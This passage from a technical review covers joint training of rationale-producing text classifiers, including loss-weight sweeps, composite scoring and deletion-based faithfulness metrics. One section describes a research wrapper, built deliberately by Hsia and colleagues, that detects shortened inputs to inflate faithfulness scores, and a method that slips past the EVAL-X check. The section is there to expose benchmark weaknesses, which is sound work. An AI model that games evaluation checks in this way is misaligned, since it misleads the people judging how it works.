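The rule in step 2 also corrects for differences in scale. If someone summed the plausibility loss over the 25 words of the review instead of averaging it, A and B would have plausibility losses of 25 and 7.5. The rule would then give weights of 0.978 and 0.022, which lead to the same model D.

Two problems limit its use for joint rationale training. First, each run must find the true minimum for its weights, but a fully trained Transformer gives a somewhat different result with every random seed. Second, with three or more losses, the weights that give neighbouring models equal totals can be negative, and a negative weight would train the model to make that loss worse. Raimundo and colleagues avoid negative weights by choosing each new set with a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle. Their extension, MONISE, could in principle work with UNIREX's four losses,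 but it still needs each run to find the true minimum.

### How the scores move along the curve

Resck and colleagues used three classifiers: DistilBERT and BERT-Mini, both small versions of BERT, and a logistic regression on word frequencies (TF-IDF). The datasets were HateXplain without its "offensive" posts; TSE, a collection of positive and negative tweets; and film reviews. They trained with two or five random selections per text and scored the words with LIME or SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

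Thirty DistilBERT models were trained on HateXplain. As the weight on the contrastive loss increased, AUPRC rose and accuracy fell slightly, but beyond a certain weight both fell. The model with the highest AUPRC gained 1.1 points in agreement with human highlights and lost 0.8 points of accuracy from the original 84.8 percent. Sufficiency improved a lot, and comprehensiveness fell a little.

Resck and colleagues then picked one model from each curve by eye. The table compares these models with classifiers trained on the task loss alone, using LIME and two random selections. Changes in accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table restores it, so a negative change in sufficiency is an improvement.

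| Dataset | Classifier | Task weight w₁ | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| | BERT-Mini | 0.29 | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.002 | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 0.12 | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
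| | BERT-Mini | 0.26 | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.09 | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| TSE | DistilBERT | 0.64 | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| | BERT-Mini | 0.19 | +0.37 | +0.64 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.42 | +0.24 | +0.40 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Whether comprehensiveness falls seems to depend on the dataset. Across both explainers and both numbers of random selections, it fell in all twelve comparisons on HateXplain but held steady or rose in all eight comparisons on TSE with DistilBERT and BERT-Mini. LIME and SHAP often explain the same trained model, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments.

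Most of the gains in agreement are too small to show how much accuracy or faithfulness a model would lose by agreeing more closely with human highlights. On film reviews, an AUPRC gain of 0.50 points took DistilBERT from about 11.4 to 11.9 percent, compared with about 8 percent for random scores. UNIREX's two-network model reached 94 percent on the ERASER version of these reviews. The accuracy changes are also tiny, all multiples of 0.28 points, which is one review in a test set of 360. The one large gain in the table, for TF-IDF on HateXplain, came with the largest losses of accuracy and comprehensiveness.

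A larger model, BERT-Large, doesn't fit that pattern on HateXplain. Its AUPRC measured with SHAP rose by 8.8 points and its comprehensiveness by 0.06, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. With LIME, AUPRC rose by just 2.5 points, so the apparent size of the gain depends heavily on the explainer.

A low task weight could also improve sufficiency without making the rationales more faithful, by making the classifier less confident on full texts. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure a drop from that confidence, so both would tend to shrink, which counts as worse for comprehensiveness and better for sufficiency. This can't easily explain a sufficiency change of 0.40 alongside a comprehensiveness change of 0.05, but it may account for part of the pattern. Plotting average confidence on full texts along the curve would show how much.

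Resck and colleagues also report that the benefit went mainly to badly explained texts. Among HateXplain posts whose original AUPRC was below 1, the average rose by 3.3 points, while posts that began at 1 lost less than a point. Some of this would happen without any change to the classifier, because LIME's scores vary between runs and a post that starts with a perfect score can only stay there or fall. Running LIME twice on the original model would show how large this effect is.

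They argue that accuracy and AUPRC trade off because, on all but one curve, no single model was best on both. But chance alone would usually produce that result. If 30 models had completely random accuracies and AUPRCs, one model would be best on both only once in 30 curves, and about four models per curve would be Pareto-optimal. The steady movement of the scores as the weights change is better evidence of a trade-off, but it is mixed, since on TSE the TF-IDF classifier gained on both measures.

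Resck and colleagues compared their contrastive loss with HateXplain's attention loss, using BERT and all three labels. They varied the attention loss's weight from 0.001 to 100. The two models they picked had similar accuracy (66.5 percent with the contrastive loss, 67.5 with the attention loss) and similar AUPRC (73.0 and 72.0). The attention loss scored much higher on comprehensiveness (0.53, against 0.40 for the contrastive loss), while the contrastive loss was ahead by 0.02 on sufficiency. The attention loss's trade-off curve was more jagged because that method trains the whole network, with random variation between runs.

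They also tested DistilBERT on HatEval, a different collection of hateful tweets. The model picked for HateXplain gained 0.5 points of accuracy on HatEval. Another model on the curve gained 1.3 points on HatEval but lost 3.6 on HateXplain. Models that rely more on highlighted words may therefore transfer better to new data, but the only evidence comes from one classifier and one pair of datasets.

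### How little of the curve UNIREX covers

The task weights in the table range from 0.002 to 0.64, except for one model explained with SHAP, which had 0.81. The contrastive loss therefore had between about a quarter of the task loss's weight and 499 times as much. Chan and colleagues tried only 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each of UNIREX's three added losses. Their plausibility loss had between half the task loss's weight and the same weight, a range of only a factor of two. The same weight may not have the same effect in both methods, because the losses differ.

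Chan and colleagues trained each method with different combinations of loss weights, picked one combination per method using a composite score on the development set, and report results only for those. A weight of 0.5 usually worked best for both faithfulness losses, but it was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have done better. They don't say which plausibility weight worked best.

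The plausibility weight hardly matters in the two-network version, so the 27 combinations are effectively about nine. The UNIREX results therefore show that a good balance exists within this small range, but they don't show how agreement and faithfulness change as one loss gains weight over the others.

Chan and colleagues ran one test that reaches the ends of a trade-off curve. They trained the shared-encoder version on SST with only one of the faithfulness losses, which is the same as setting the other's weight to zero. They kept the plausibility loss throughout.

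| Faithfulness losses | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 ± 0.048 | 0.310 ± 0.049 | 0.828 | 93.6% |
| Sufficiency only | 0.166 ± 0.003 | 0.152 ± 0.012 | 0.837 | 94.2% |
| Both | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.113 ± 0.013 | 0.826 | 93.7% |

Adding the sufficiency loss to the comprehensiveness loss improved sufficiency by 0.197, nearly seven times the standard error. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.048, which is within the noise. Adding the comprehensiveness loss to the sufficiency loss improved both scores. These results support Chan and colleagues' conclusion that the two losses complement each other.

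Training on only one faithfulness loss is also risky, because the other score may not improve. With the comprehensiveness loss alone, sufficiency was 0.310, slightly worse than the 0.255 of UNIREX's two-network model without any faithfulness loss. The task model had learned to lose confidence when the rationale was missing, but not to predict from the rationale alone.

AUPRC changed by only about 0.01 in this test, so we can learn little from it about agreement with human highlights. The SST runs with larger extractor heads are more informative, since larger heads raised agreement and tended to worsen sufficiency. A plot of agreement against faithfulness should therefore hold the extractor's size fixed, or it will mix the effect of size with the effect of the loss weights.

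Ghasemi Madani and Minervini came closest to a proper sweep of a jointly trained model by testing nine weight combinations for REFER on CoS-E, but scores on that dataset are too noisy for nine points to establish the shape of the trade-off curve.

### Automatic weights and conflicting gradients

Multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, has many methods for adjusting the balance between losses during training. Some change the loss weights from step to step, and others change the gradients when two losses pull a parameter in opposite directions.

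One common method removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. Suppose a network has two parameters, a task gradient of (1, 0) and a plausibility gradient of (−0.5, 1). The plain sum is (0.5, 1). The method changes the plausibility gradient to (0, 1) and the task gradient to (0.8, 0.4), for a sum of (0.8, 1.4). Weighting the original task gradient by 1.5 and the original plausibility gradient by 1.4 gives the same sum, so in this example the method is equivalent to taking a larger step with nearly equal weights.

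Well-chosen fixed weights are hard to beat. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that adding the losses together matched or outperformed more complex methods on popular supervised and reinforcement-learning problems, provided that training also used standard regularization and stabilization. They suggest that many of the complex methods work partly as regularizers. Most of these methods also need a separate gradient for every loss, which takes extra memory and time.

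*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion on language and vision tasks. Fixed weights could match the specialized methods both in training and on new data. Some earlier comparisons had made the specialized methods look better by tuning the fixed-weight baselines too little. But finding good weights required a grid search that the paper calls computationally prohibitive.

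*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that the best loss weights stayed fairly consistent across network depths and widths. When one network learned two image datasets, CIFAR and STL, the best weight always fell between 0.2 and 0.4. If rationale models behave the same way, one could sweep the weights on a small Transformer and then train only a few large ones.

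The 2025 comparison, *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, is less favourable to fixed weights. It took weights found by three specialized methods and kept them fixed throughout training. The results were competitive, but they could be much less stable from run to run. Measuring a trade-off takes more seeds when runs are unstable.

*AHA* (2025), which presents a system for detecting highlights as they occur, justifies its fixed weights by their stability and low computational overhead. It also cites the guarantee that a weighted sum leads to a Pareto-optimal point when every loss is well behaved. A rationale model's faithfulness losses jump whenever the selected words change, so they don't meet this condition.

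Researchers have tried the automatic weighting method NISE with human highlights, but it sets the weights before each run and keeps them fixed during it. The multi-task comparisons above cover other kinds of task, so it is uncertain how well the gradient-conflict methods would work on rationales. These methods can't resolve a conflict between agreement and faithfulness in the two-network version of UNIREX, because those losses never act on the same parameter, so the obvious place to try them is a shared encoder.

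Even if they worked well, methods that balance the losses automatically would each produce only one good compromise. Measuring how much faithfulness is lost for each gain in agreement requires models from the whole trade-off curve, including bad compromises. Fixed weights are better for this.

### A sweep to run

The experiment below varies the plausibility weight over a much wider range than UNIREX did. It uses REFER's design, in which an estimated gradient lets the faithfulness losses train the extractor. MultiRC and e-SNLI make a good pair of datasets because UNIREX's faithfulness scores got much worse on MultiRC but barely changed on e-SNLI.

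| Setting | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Task weight | 1 |
| Plausibility weight α_p | 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 |
| Faithfulness weights α_c and α_s | both 0, then both 0.5 |
| Random seeds | 5, the same five for every weight |
| Plausibility loss | full binary cross-entropy, averaged over words |
| Held fixed | extractor size, rationale lengths, learning rate, rule for choosing the epoch |

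This makes 100 runs per dataset, including the four combinations of losses needed to separate the effect of the highlights from that of the faithfulness losses. When all the added weights are zero, nothing trains the extractor, so an attribution method has to score the words for that run. If 100 runs are too many, α_p values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 are a reasonable start.

Picking one rationale length at random for each batch, instead of using all five, reduces the computation per run. The task model then runs three times per text instead of eleven, and the losses still average to the same value over many batches.

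Five seeds per weight should be enough to detect a fall of 0.05 in comprehensiveness across the range of weights, if the trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The shared encoder's comprehensiveness on MultiRC had a spread of about 0.04, so comparing five runs at the lowest weight with five at the highest gives a standard error of 0.025. Fitting a line through all nine nonzero weights reduces the standard error to about 0.018, and a fall of 0.05 would then be nearly three standard errors. If the points clearly follow a curve, the lowest and highest weights need about twelve seeds each to detect the same fall with similar confidence.

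Three plots, all made from development data, would show most of what matters:

- Task score, AUPRC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each against α_p on a logarithmic scale, with a dot for every seed. AUPRC should level off at both ends. If it is still rising at 100, the range is too short.
- Comprehensiveness against AUPRC, and sufficiency against AUPRC, with lines joining the averages in order of α_p. A steady fall in comprehensiveness as AUPRC rises is a trade-off. A flat line that drops only at the far right means that most of the agreement comes free.
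- The average training losses for plausibility and faithfulness, plotted against each other.

The last plot shows where to add runs. If two neighbouring weights leave a wide gap, the NISE rule gives a weight between them, provided their task losses are nearly equal. If new runs still land at one end of the gap or the other, the curve probably bends inward there, and a ceiling on the plausibility loss is the way to reach the models in between.

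Average confidence on full texts and the gradient size of each weighted loss are also worth plotting. Falling confidence can make sufficiency look better even if the model still uses the same words. The gradient sizes show whether the plausibility loss was weak at α_p = 0.01 and dominant at α_p = 100, which the weights alone don't show.

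## Choosing one model when the goals disagree

A sweep over the loss weights produces many trained models, and usually none is best on accuracy, agreement and faithfulness at once. Choosing a model therefore means deciding how much of one goal to give up for another. Chan and colleagues choose with a combined score called Normalized Relative Gain (NRG), and Ghasemi Madani and Minervini use the same score for REFER. The main results in both papers are gains in NRG.

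### How the combined score works

NRG puts every score on a scale from 0, for the worst method in the comparison, to 1, for the best:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

For sufficiency, the highest score is the worst. Chan and colleagues average the rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency to get a faithfulness score, and the rescaled AUPRC and token F1 to get an agreement score. They use the rescaled accuracy or macro F1 as the task score, then average the three scores to get the composite.

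The table shows this calculation on SST for AA-FP, the UNIREX model that scores words with integrated gradients and trains on all the losses. The worst and best values come from the 16 methods that Chan and colleagues compare.

| Score | AA-FP | Worst | Best | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.296 | 0.012 | 0.319 | 0.925 |
| Sufficiency | 0.185 | 0.342 | 0.000 | 0.459 |
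| AUPRC | 0.4760 | 0.4206 | 0.8580 | 0.127 |
| Token F1 | 0.5023 | 0.2740 | 0.7276 | 0.503 |
| Accuracy | 93.25% | 78.78% | 94.86% | 0.900 |

Faithfulness is (0.925 + 0.459) / 2 = 0.692, agreement is 0.315 and the task score is 0.900, so the composite is 0.636. Chan and colleagues print the same composite but give the faithfulness score as 0.339, which would make the composite 0.518. The row above, for the two-network model trained without faithfulness losses, also has 0.339, so this is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect the ranking.

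### An equal average is a choice of weights

Chan and colleagues average the three goals equally because they assume the goals matter equally, and they say a weighted average is possible when the goals don't. On Movies, which method wins depends on the weights. The last column of the table weights faithfulness at 60 percent and the other two goals at 20 percent each.

| Method | Faithfulness | Agreement | Task | Equal weights | Faithfulness at 60% |
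| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared encoder, all losses (SLM-FP) | 0.362 | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.754 | 0.597 |
| FRESH | 0.732 | 0.305 | 0.899 | 0.645 | 0.680 |
| Integrated gradients, faithfulness losses (AA-F) | 0.744 | 0.189 | 0.870 | 0.601 | 0.658 |
| A2R+P | 0.764 | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.585 | 0.657 |

With equal weights on the three goals, SLM-FP has the highest composite score of all 16 methods. FRESH, a select-then-predict model that uses no human highlights, takes the lead once faithfulness has about 48 percent of the weight. It is still first at 60 percent, where SLM-FP drops to fifth. Anyone who thinks faithfulness matters as much as the other two goals together would therefore choose FRESH.

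FRESH's advantage in faithfulness comes entirely from its sufficiency score, which is zero by construction. Its comprehensiveness is lower than SLM-FP's (0.234 against 0.313), so the result also depends on weighting comprehensiveness and sufficiency equally within faithfulness.

Averages also let a good score on one goal make up for failure on another. A2R+P has the lowest macro F1 on Movies, 73 percent compared with about 95 for ordinary classifiers, but it nearly ties for second place in the last column. On MultiRC, A2R gave every text the same label, but its faithfulness score (0.404) is higher than those of UNIREX's two-network model (0.327) and shared encoder (0.377), both trained on all the losses. A constant prediction has no comprehensiveness, but it has perfect sufficiency, which raises the average.

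### How a weak method can change the winner

Adding a model that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose models K, L and M are ranked by the average of their rescaled accuracy and rescaled AUPRC. Adding a fourth model, W, can change their order even if W is no better than any of them on either measure.

| Model | Accuracy | AUPRC | Combined score without W | Combined score with W |
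| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 94% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83 |
| L | 90% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 |
| M | 92% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.48 + 0.00 = 0.48 |
| W | 54% | 0.50 | | 0.00 |

Without W, the accuracies range from 90 to 94 percent, so K's four-point lead over L covers the whole scale. Including W extends the scale down to 54 percent, so the same four points cover only a tenth of it. L's better AUPRC then puts it ahead of K, although neither model has changed.

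This happens with the real scores too. On e-SNLI, FRESH+P has a composite score of 0.746 and SGT+P has 0.608. Removing A2R, which had the lowest macro F1, lowers FRESH+P's composite to 0.575, behind SGT+P's at 0.603. A2R's macro F1 had a spread of 14 points over three seeds, so the bottom of the scale was very uncertain.

On SST, the four select-then-predict models have much lower accuracy than the rest. With them in the comparison, the two-network model trained on all the losses scores 0.897, ahead of the 0.770 for the one trained without faithfulness losses. Excluding them lowers the first model's score to 0.736 and puts it behind. The two models differ in accuracy by about one point, roughly the gap between two sets of ordinary classifiers trained on the same loss. One point of accuracy counts as much as 0.04 of comprehensiveness in the full comparison and 0.32 in the smaller one, which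 is more than the difference in comprehensiveness between the best and worst methods.

Decision analysts call this problem rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who found that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the others. Saaty and Vargas replied that some reversals are legitimate, because a new option can change the context of the decision. For example, a new rationale model might show that much higher accuracy is possible. But A2R's poor result on e-SNLI is no reason to care less about accuracy.

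Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents these reversals. *PEJWAK* (2026) presents a method for ranking options on several criteria. In one of its tests, adding an option that was worse than every other on all five criteria reversed the order of three pairs of options when the scales depended on the options present. With fixed scales and weights, adding or removing an option can't change the other options' scores.

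For rationale models, the accuracy scale could start at the accuracy of always predicting the most common label, and the AUPRC scale at the average for random word scores. Carton and colleagues already normalize sufficiency and comprehensiveness against an empty input, which doesn't depend on the other methods. The ends of the scales still determine how much a gain in accuracy counts against a loss in agreement, but fixing them makes that choice visible. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) points out that when a criterion's full range is unknown, a new option may fall outside the scale. This matters less here because accuracy and AUPRC always lie between 0 and 1.

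The easiest way to check results already published as NRG is to remove the clearly inferior methods and recalculate. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) suggests testing its own ranking method in a similar way, by removing every option that the top-ranked one dominates and ranking the rest again.

Chan and colleagues also used the composite to choose loss weights, rescaling each score over the weight combinations they tried for one method. In the two-network version, the weights hardly affect agreement, so most of the variation in the agreement scores, AUPRC and token F1, is probably noise. Rescaling stretches this noise to the full range from 0 to 1, and agreement makes up a third of the composite, so some of the chosen weights may have scored highest by chance.

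### What the 32.9 percent gain measures

Chan and colleagues report that their best configuration beats the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9 percent NRG. The figure matches a comparison of average composite scores over the five datasets, which are 0.820 for SLM-FP and 0.617 for A2R+P.

| Average over five datasets | SLM-FP | A2R+P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 0.529 | 0.678 |
| Agreement | 0.976 | 0.978 |
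| Task | 0.956 | 0.194 |
| Composite | 0.820 | 0.617 |

SLM-FP's advantage over A2R+P comes entirely from its task score. Its agreement score is about the same, and its faithfulness score is lower. A2R+P barely beat guessing on CoS-E and did little better on MultiRC. If its task score had been about 0.80, it would have tied with SLM-FP.

The gain therefore shows that UNIREX combines good labels with close agreement much better than this baseline did, not that accuracy, agreement or faithfulness rose by a third. The percentage also depends on which methods are compared, because zero on the NRG scale is the worst result among them. The two-network model trained without faithfulness losses is a more useful comparison, since it also has accurate labels and close agreement. Its composite averages 0.748, so SLM-FP's gain over it is about 10 percent.

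Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's headline gains need the same care. They report improvements of 11 percent on e-SNLI and 3 percent on CoS-E in their abstract. In their tables, REFER has a composite score of 0.957 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.838 for the best UNIREX model, a gain of 14 percent. On CoS-E, REFER scores 0.808 and the best UNIREX model scores 0.813, a small loss for REFER.

Composite scores from the two papers aren't comparable either. Integrated gradients score 0.596 on e-SNLI in the UNIREX table and 0.530 in the REFER table, although the raw scores are the same. Most of the difference comes from the agreement score, because the REFER table omits the methods that had the lowest AUPRC and the lowest token F1.

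### Setting minimum scores

An alternative to averaging the goals is to set minimums for accuracy and faithfulness, then choose, from the models that meet both, the one that agrees best with human highlights. A2R+P would fail any reasonable accuracy requirement on Movies, however well it agreed with the highlights. The minimums are also stated in ordinary units, as in "at most two points less accurate than the current classifier", so they don't depend on which other methods are available.

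Suppose a model for MultiRC must have a macro F1 within two points of the ordinary classifier's 69.8 percent and a comprehensiveness of at least 0.15. Of the 16 methods, SLM-FP has the highest AUPRC (0.717) among those that meet both requirements. If the minimum comprehensiveness rises to 0.20, SLM-FP falls short by 0.002, and plain gradients becomes the best choice, with an AUPRC of 0.223.

SLM-FP's comprehensiveness has a spread of 0.038 over three seeds, so missing the minimum by 0.002 is too small a difference to be meaningful. When selecting a model by minimum scores, trying slightly higher and lower minimums is useful too. If the selected model changes as sharply as it does here, reasonable next steps are to train more seeds or consider whether meeting the exact minimum justifies giving up that much agreement with human highlights.

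Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need separate minimums. With a single requirement on their average, a constant predictor could again pass because its good sufficiency would make up for its lack of comprehensiveness.

### Reporting the whole Pareto set

Reporting every Pareto-optimal model leaves the trade-off to the people who will use them. Resck and colleagues note that, without further criteria, no model in the set is definitively the best, and they describe their own selections as partly a matter of "good judgment". One of their choices was obvious, because agreement improved with almost no loss of accuracy, but another lowered accuracy by 9 points to raise AUPRC by 7, an exchange only some users would accept.

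With several scores, though, the Pareto set may exclude few models. On Movies, 13 of the 16 methods are Pareto-optimal on macro F1, AUPRC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They include A2R+P, which has a macro F1 of 73 percent, and L2E, a network trained to imitate integrated gradients, which has a comprehensiveness of zero. Noise can also put models in the set, because a tiny lead on one score is enough. It helps to apply minimum scores first and then report the Pareto set of the remaining models, with the spread over seeds.

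### Comparing sets by hypervolume

Hypervolume measures how good a whole set of models is, which makes it useful for comparing two training methods that each produce a trade-off curve. With two goals, each model is one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a fixed reference point, usually the worst acceptable score on each goal. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once.

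With a reference point of 80 percent accuracy and an AUPRC of 0.40, K's rectangle has an area of 14 × 0.30 = 4.2, and L's has an area of 10 × 0.40 = 4.0. They overlap by 10 × 0.30 = 3.0, so together they cover 5.2. M's rectangle lies inside K's, so it adds nothing. W adds nothing either, because it is below the minimum accuracy.

Choosing the reference point still amounts to choosing weights. Here K covers more area than L, but with a minimum accuracy of 60 percent, L would cover 12.0 and K 10.2. Researchers should therefore fix the reference point before they see the results. Both methods also need the same number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to add area by luck.

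### Auditing a model and helping a moderator

Someone auditing a classifier already in use wants to know what it relies on. The auditor should keep the classifier fixed, since joint training would produce a different one. The auditor should then choose the extractor with the best faithfulness scores, regardless of its agreement with human highlights. If a film-review classifier relies on the word "harbour", the extractor with the best agreement could hide that.

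A content moderator uses the highlighted words to quickly find the offending passage in a post the classifier has flagged. For this use, it makes sense to set minimum scores for accuracy and faithfulness, then choose the model that agrees best with human highlights. The team can base the minimum accuracy on how many wrongly flagged posts it has time to review.

Good agreement with human highlights isn't enough by itself. In Chan and colleagues' user study on SST, five annotators looked at snippets with highlighted words and guessed the label the model had predicted. The two-network UNIREX model trained on all the losses and A2R+P had almost the same agreement with human highlights on SST (AUPRC of 0.858 and 0.856), but people guessed correctly 84 percent of the time for the UNIREX model and only 41 percent for A2R+P. Chan and colleagues explain that A2R+P often predicted the wrong label while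 marking words that supported the right one. This is hard to reconcile with its 81 percent accuracy on the full test set, so the sample or the run may have been unusual. But moderators could easily encounter such mismatches on posts the classifier gets wrong, so a trial with moderators should include plenty of those posts.

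## Checking that the scores mean what they seem to mean

In joint training, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses are computed by deleting words in much the same way as in the tests that later score the model. Good scores may therefore mean that the task model has come to rely on the rationale when it processes complete texts, which is the purpose of the losses. But the model may instead have learned to produce outputs that score well when words are missing, without changing how it processes complete texts.

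Without its five rationale words, the film review reads "The plot drags in the middle, the is and the final scene, set at the old harbour, is, funny and." A task model could learn to detect such gaps and give each label a probability of 0.50 whenever it finds one. On complete reviews, it might still predict "positive" from "harbour" with a probability of 0.90. Its comprehensiveness would then be 0.40, even though it ignores "superb" and "warm". Sufficiency is harder to improve this way, because the model has to use the rationale alone to reproduce the label it predicted for the complete review.

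Chan and colleagues trained an SST model on random rationales, and its comprehensiveness was higher than that of integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier. No model can predict which words of a new review a random number generator will pick, so the task model had probably become more sensitive to missing words in general. The size of the effect is uncertain because they don't report random deletions for the ordinary classifier.

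### A wrapper that raises the scores

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built the extreme version. They started with a BERT classifier and a method for scoring tokens, and took the top-scoring 10 percent as the rationale. They then trained a second BERT model, the case detector, to recognize whether an input was a full text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. For the last two, it also had to identify the label the classifier had predicted for the full text.

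A wrapper around the two models passes full texts to the original classifier. It gives the identified label a probability of 1 if the detector finds a rationale alone, and 0 if the detector finds a text without its rationale. With a perfect detector, predictions and rationales for ordinary texts don't change. But the film review would have a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of −0.10, the best scores possible for a classifier that gives the label a probability of 0.90 on the full text.

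The table gives the scores before and after adding the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses the original sign, so lower sufficiency is better.

| Dataset | Words scored by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movies | Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| | LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
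| | Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.28 → 0.68 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.68 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| | LIME | 0.31 → 0.77 | 0.23 → 0.04 |
| | Random | 0.10 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.29 |

Random words scored higher on comprehensiveness with the wrapper than any real method did without it. Sufficiency changed less, partly because it had little room to improve on Movies, where the classifier already gave its predicted label a probability of about 86 percent from the rationale alone. Macro F1 stayed at 92.4 on Movies and fell by at most 1.1 points on MultiRC, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified a full text as a shortened one. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness rose by 0.63 on average and sufficiency improved by 0.20. But the BoolQ scores for random words are identical to those for Movies, so one set is probably a copying error.

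Joint training doesn't add such a wrapper, but it does give the task model the same three versions of each text that the detector learned from, along with losses that reward different behaviour on each version. Hsia and colleagues' results show how much a model could gain by treating the versions differently, but not that UNIREX or REFER got their scores this way.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a check for select-then-predict models that pass the label through a private code. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and their correct labels. The evaluator isn't trained on the code, so its accuracy should drop sharply on rationales that use one. Hsia and colleagues avoided such a code by taking the classifier's predicted label and selecting the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per Movies review, the evaluator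 was 83.7 percent accurate, against 92.5 percent for the classifier, a drop small enough to pass. EVAL-X can therefore detect meaningless codes but can miss a selector that predicts the label first and then picks readable words to support it.

### Why gaps distort even an ordinary classifier's scores

Deletion tests can be unreliable even if nobody trains on them. If a classifier has been trained only on complete texts, its output on texts with missing words depends partly on accidents such as the random seed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose BERT is trained to classify the sentiment of single words, and a test then replaces each word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Every word's importance then depends on the model's output for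 that placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. People expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

To test how the method of removing words affects accuracy, they trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SST-2 (a two-label version of SST) and SNLI (the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI). They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. Deleting the words, as DeYoung and colleagues do, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token.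 Averaging predictions over words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

They address this by also training on shortened texts. For each text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on shortened texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

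This training also lowered comprehensiveness. With LIME rationales, it fell on all five datasets in Hase and colleagues' main results, including from 0.82 to 0.75 on SNLI and from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ. Sufficiency changed little except on SNLI, where it worsened from 0.20 to 0.27. They explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. But a model trained on fragments can also predict better from the remaining words, so losing a few important ones affects its predictions less. Part of the fall in comprehensiveness may therefore reflect a change in what the model relies on.

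### Fine-tuning on masked texts

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) uses a similar remedy but varies the amount of masking more widely. It leaves half of each batch complete and masks a random share of the words, from 0 to 100 percent, in each text of the other half. In tests with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, this didn't reduce performance on full texts, though training took about twice as many epochs. With every word masked, an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the version trained with masking did about as well as that guess.

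They also test statistically whether masked texts still look unfamiliar to the model. The test compares the network's internal values on test texts, masked according to an explanation, with its values on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar, because the test may miss a difference.

To measure faithfulness, Madsen and colleagues mask the most important words a few at a time, recalculate the importance scores after each step, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when random words are masked. On SST-2, the area between the two accuracy curves was 51.6 percent for scores based on masking one word at a time and 31.8 percent for integrated gradients. It was −3.7 percent for a simpler gradient method, so masking the words that method ranked highest reduced accuracy less than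 masking random words.

Masked fine-tuning is a good solution to the problem of unfamiliar inputs when explaining an existing type of classifier, although it changes how the classifier is fine-tuned and currently works only for masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. It is a weaker solution for joint training, because neither Madsen and colleagues nor Hase and colleagues trained with a comprehensiveness loss. That loss trains the task model to lose confidence in the correct label when the rationale is missing, whereas masked fine-tuning trains it to predict that label from incomplete texts.

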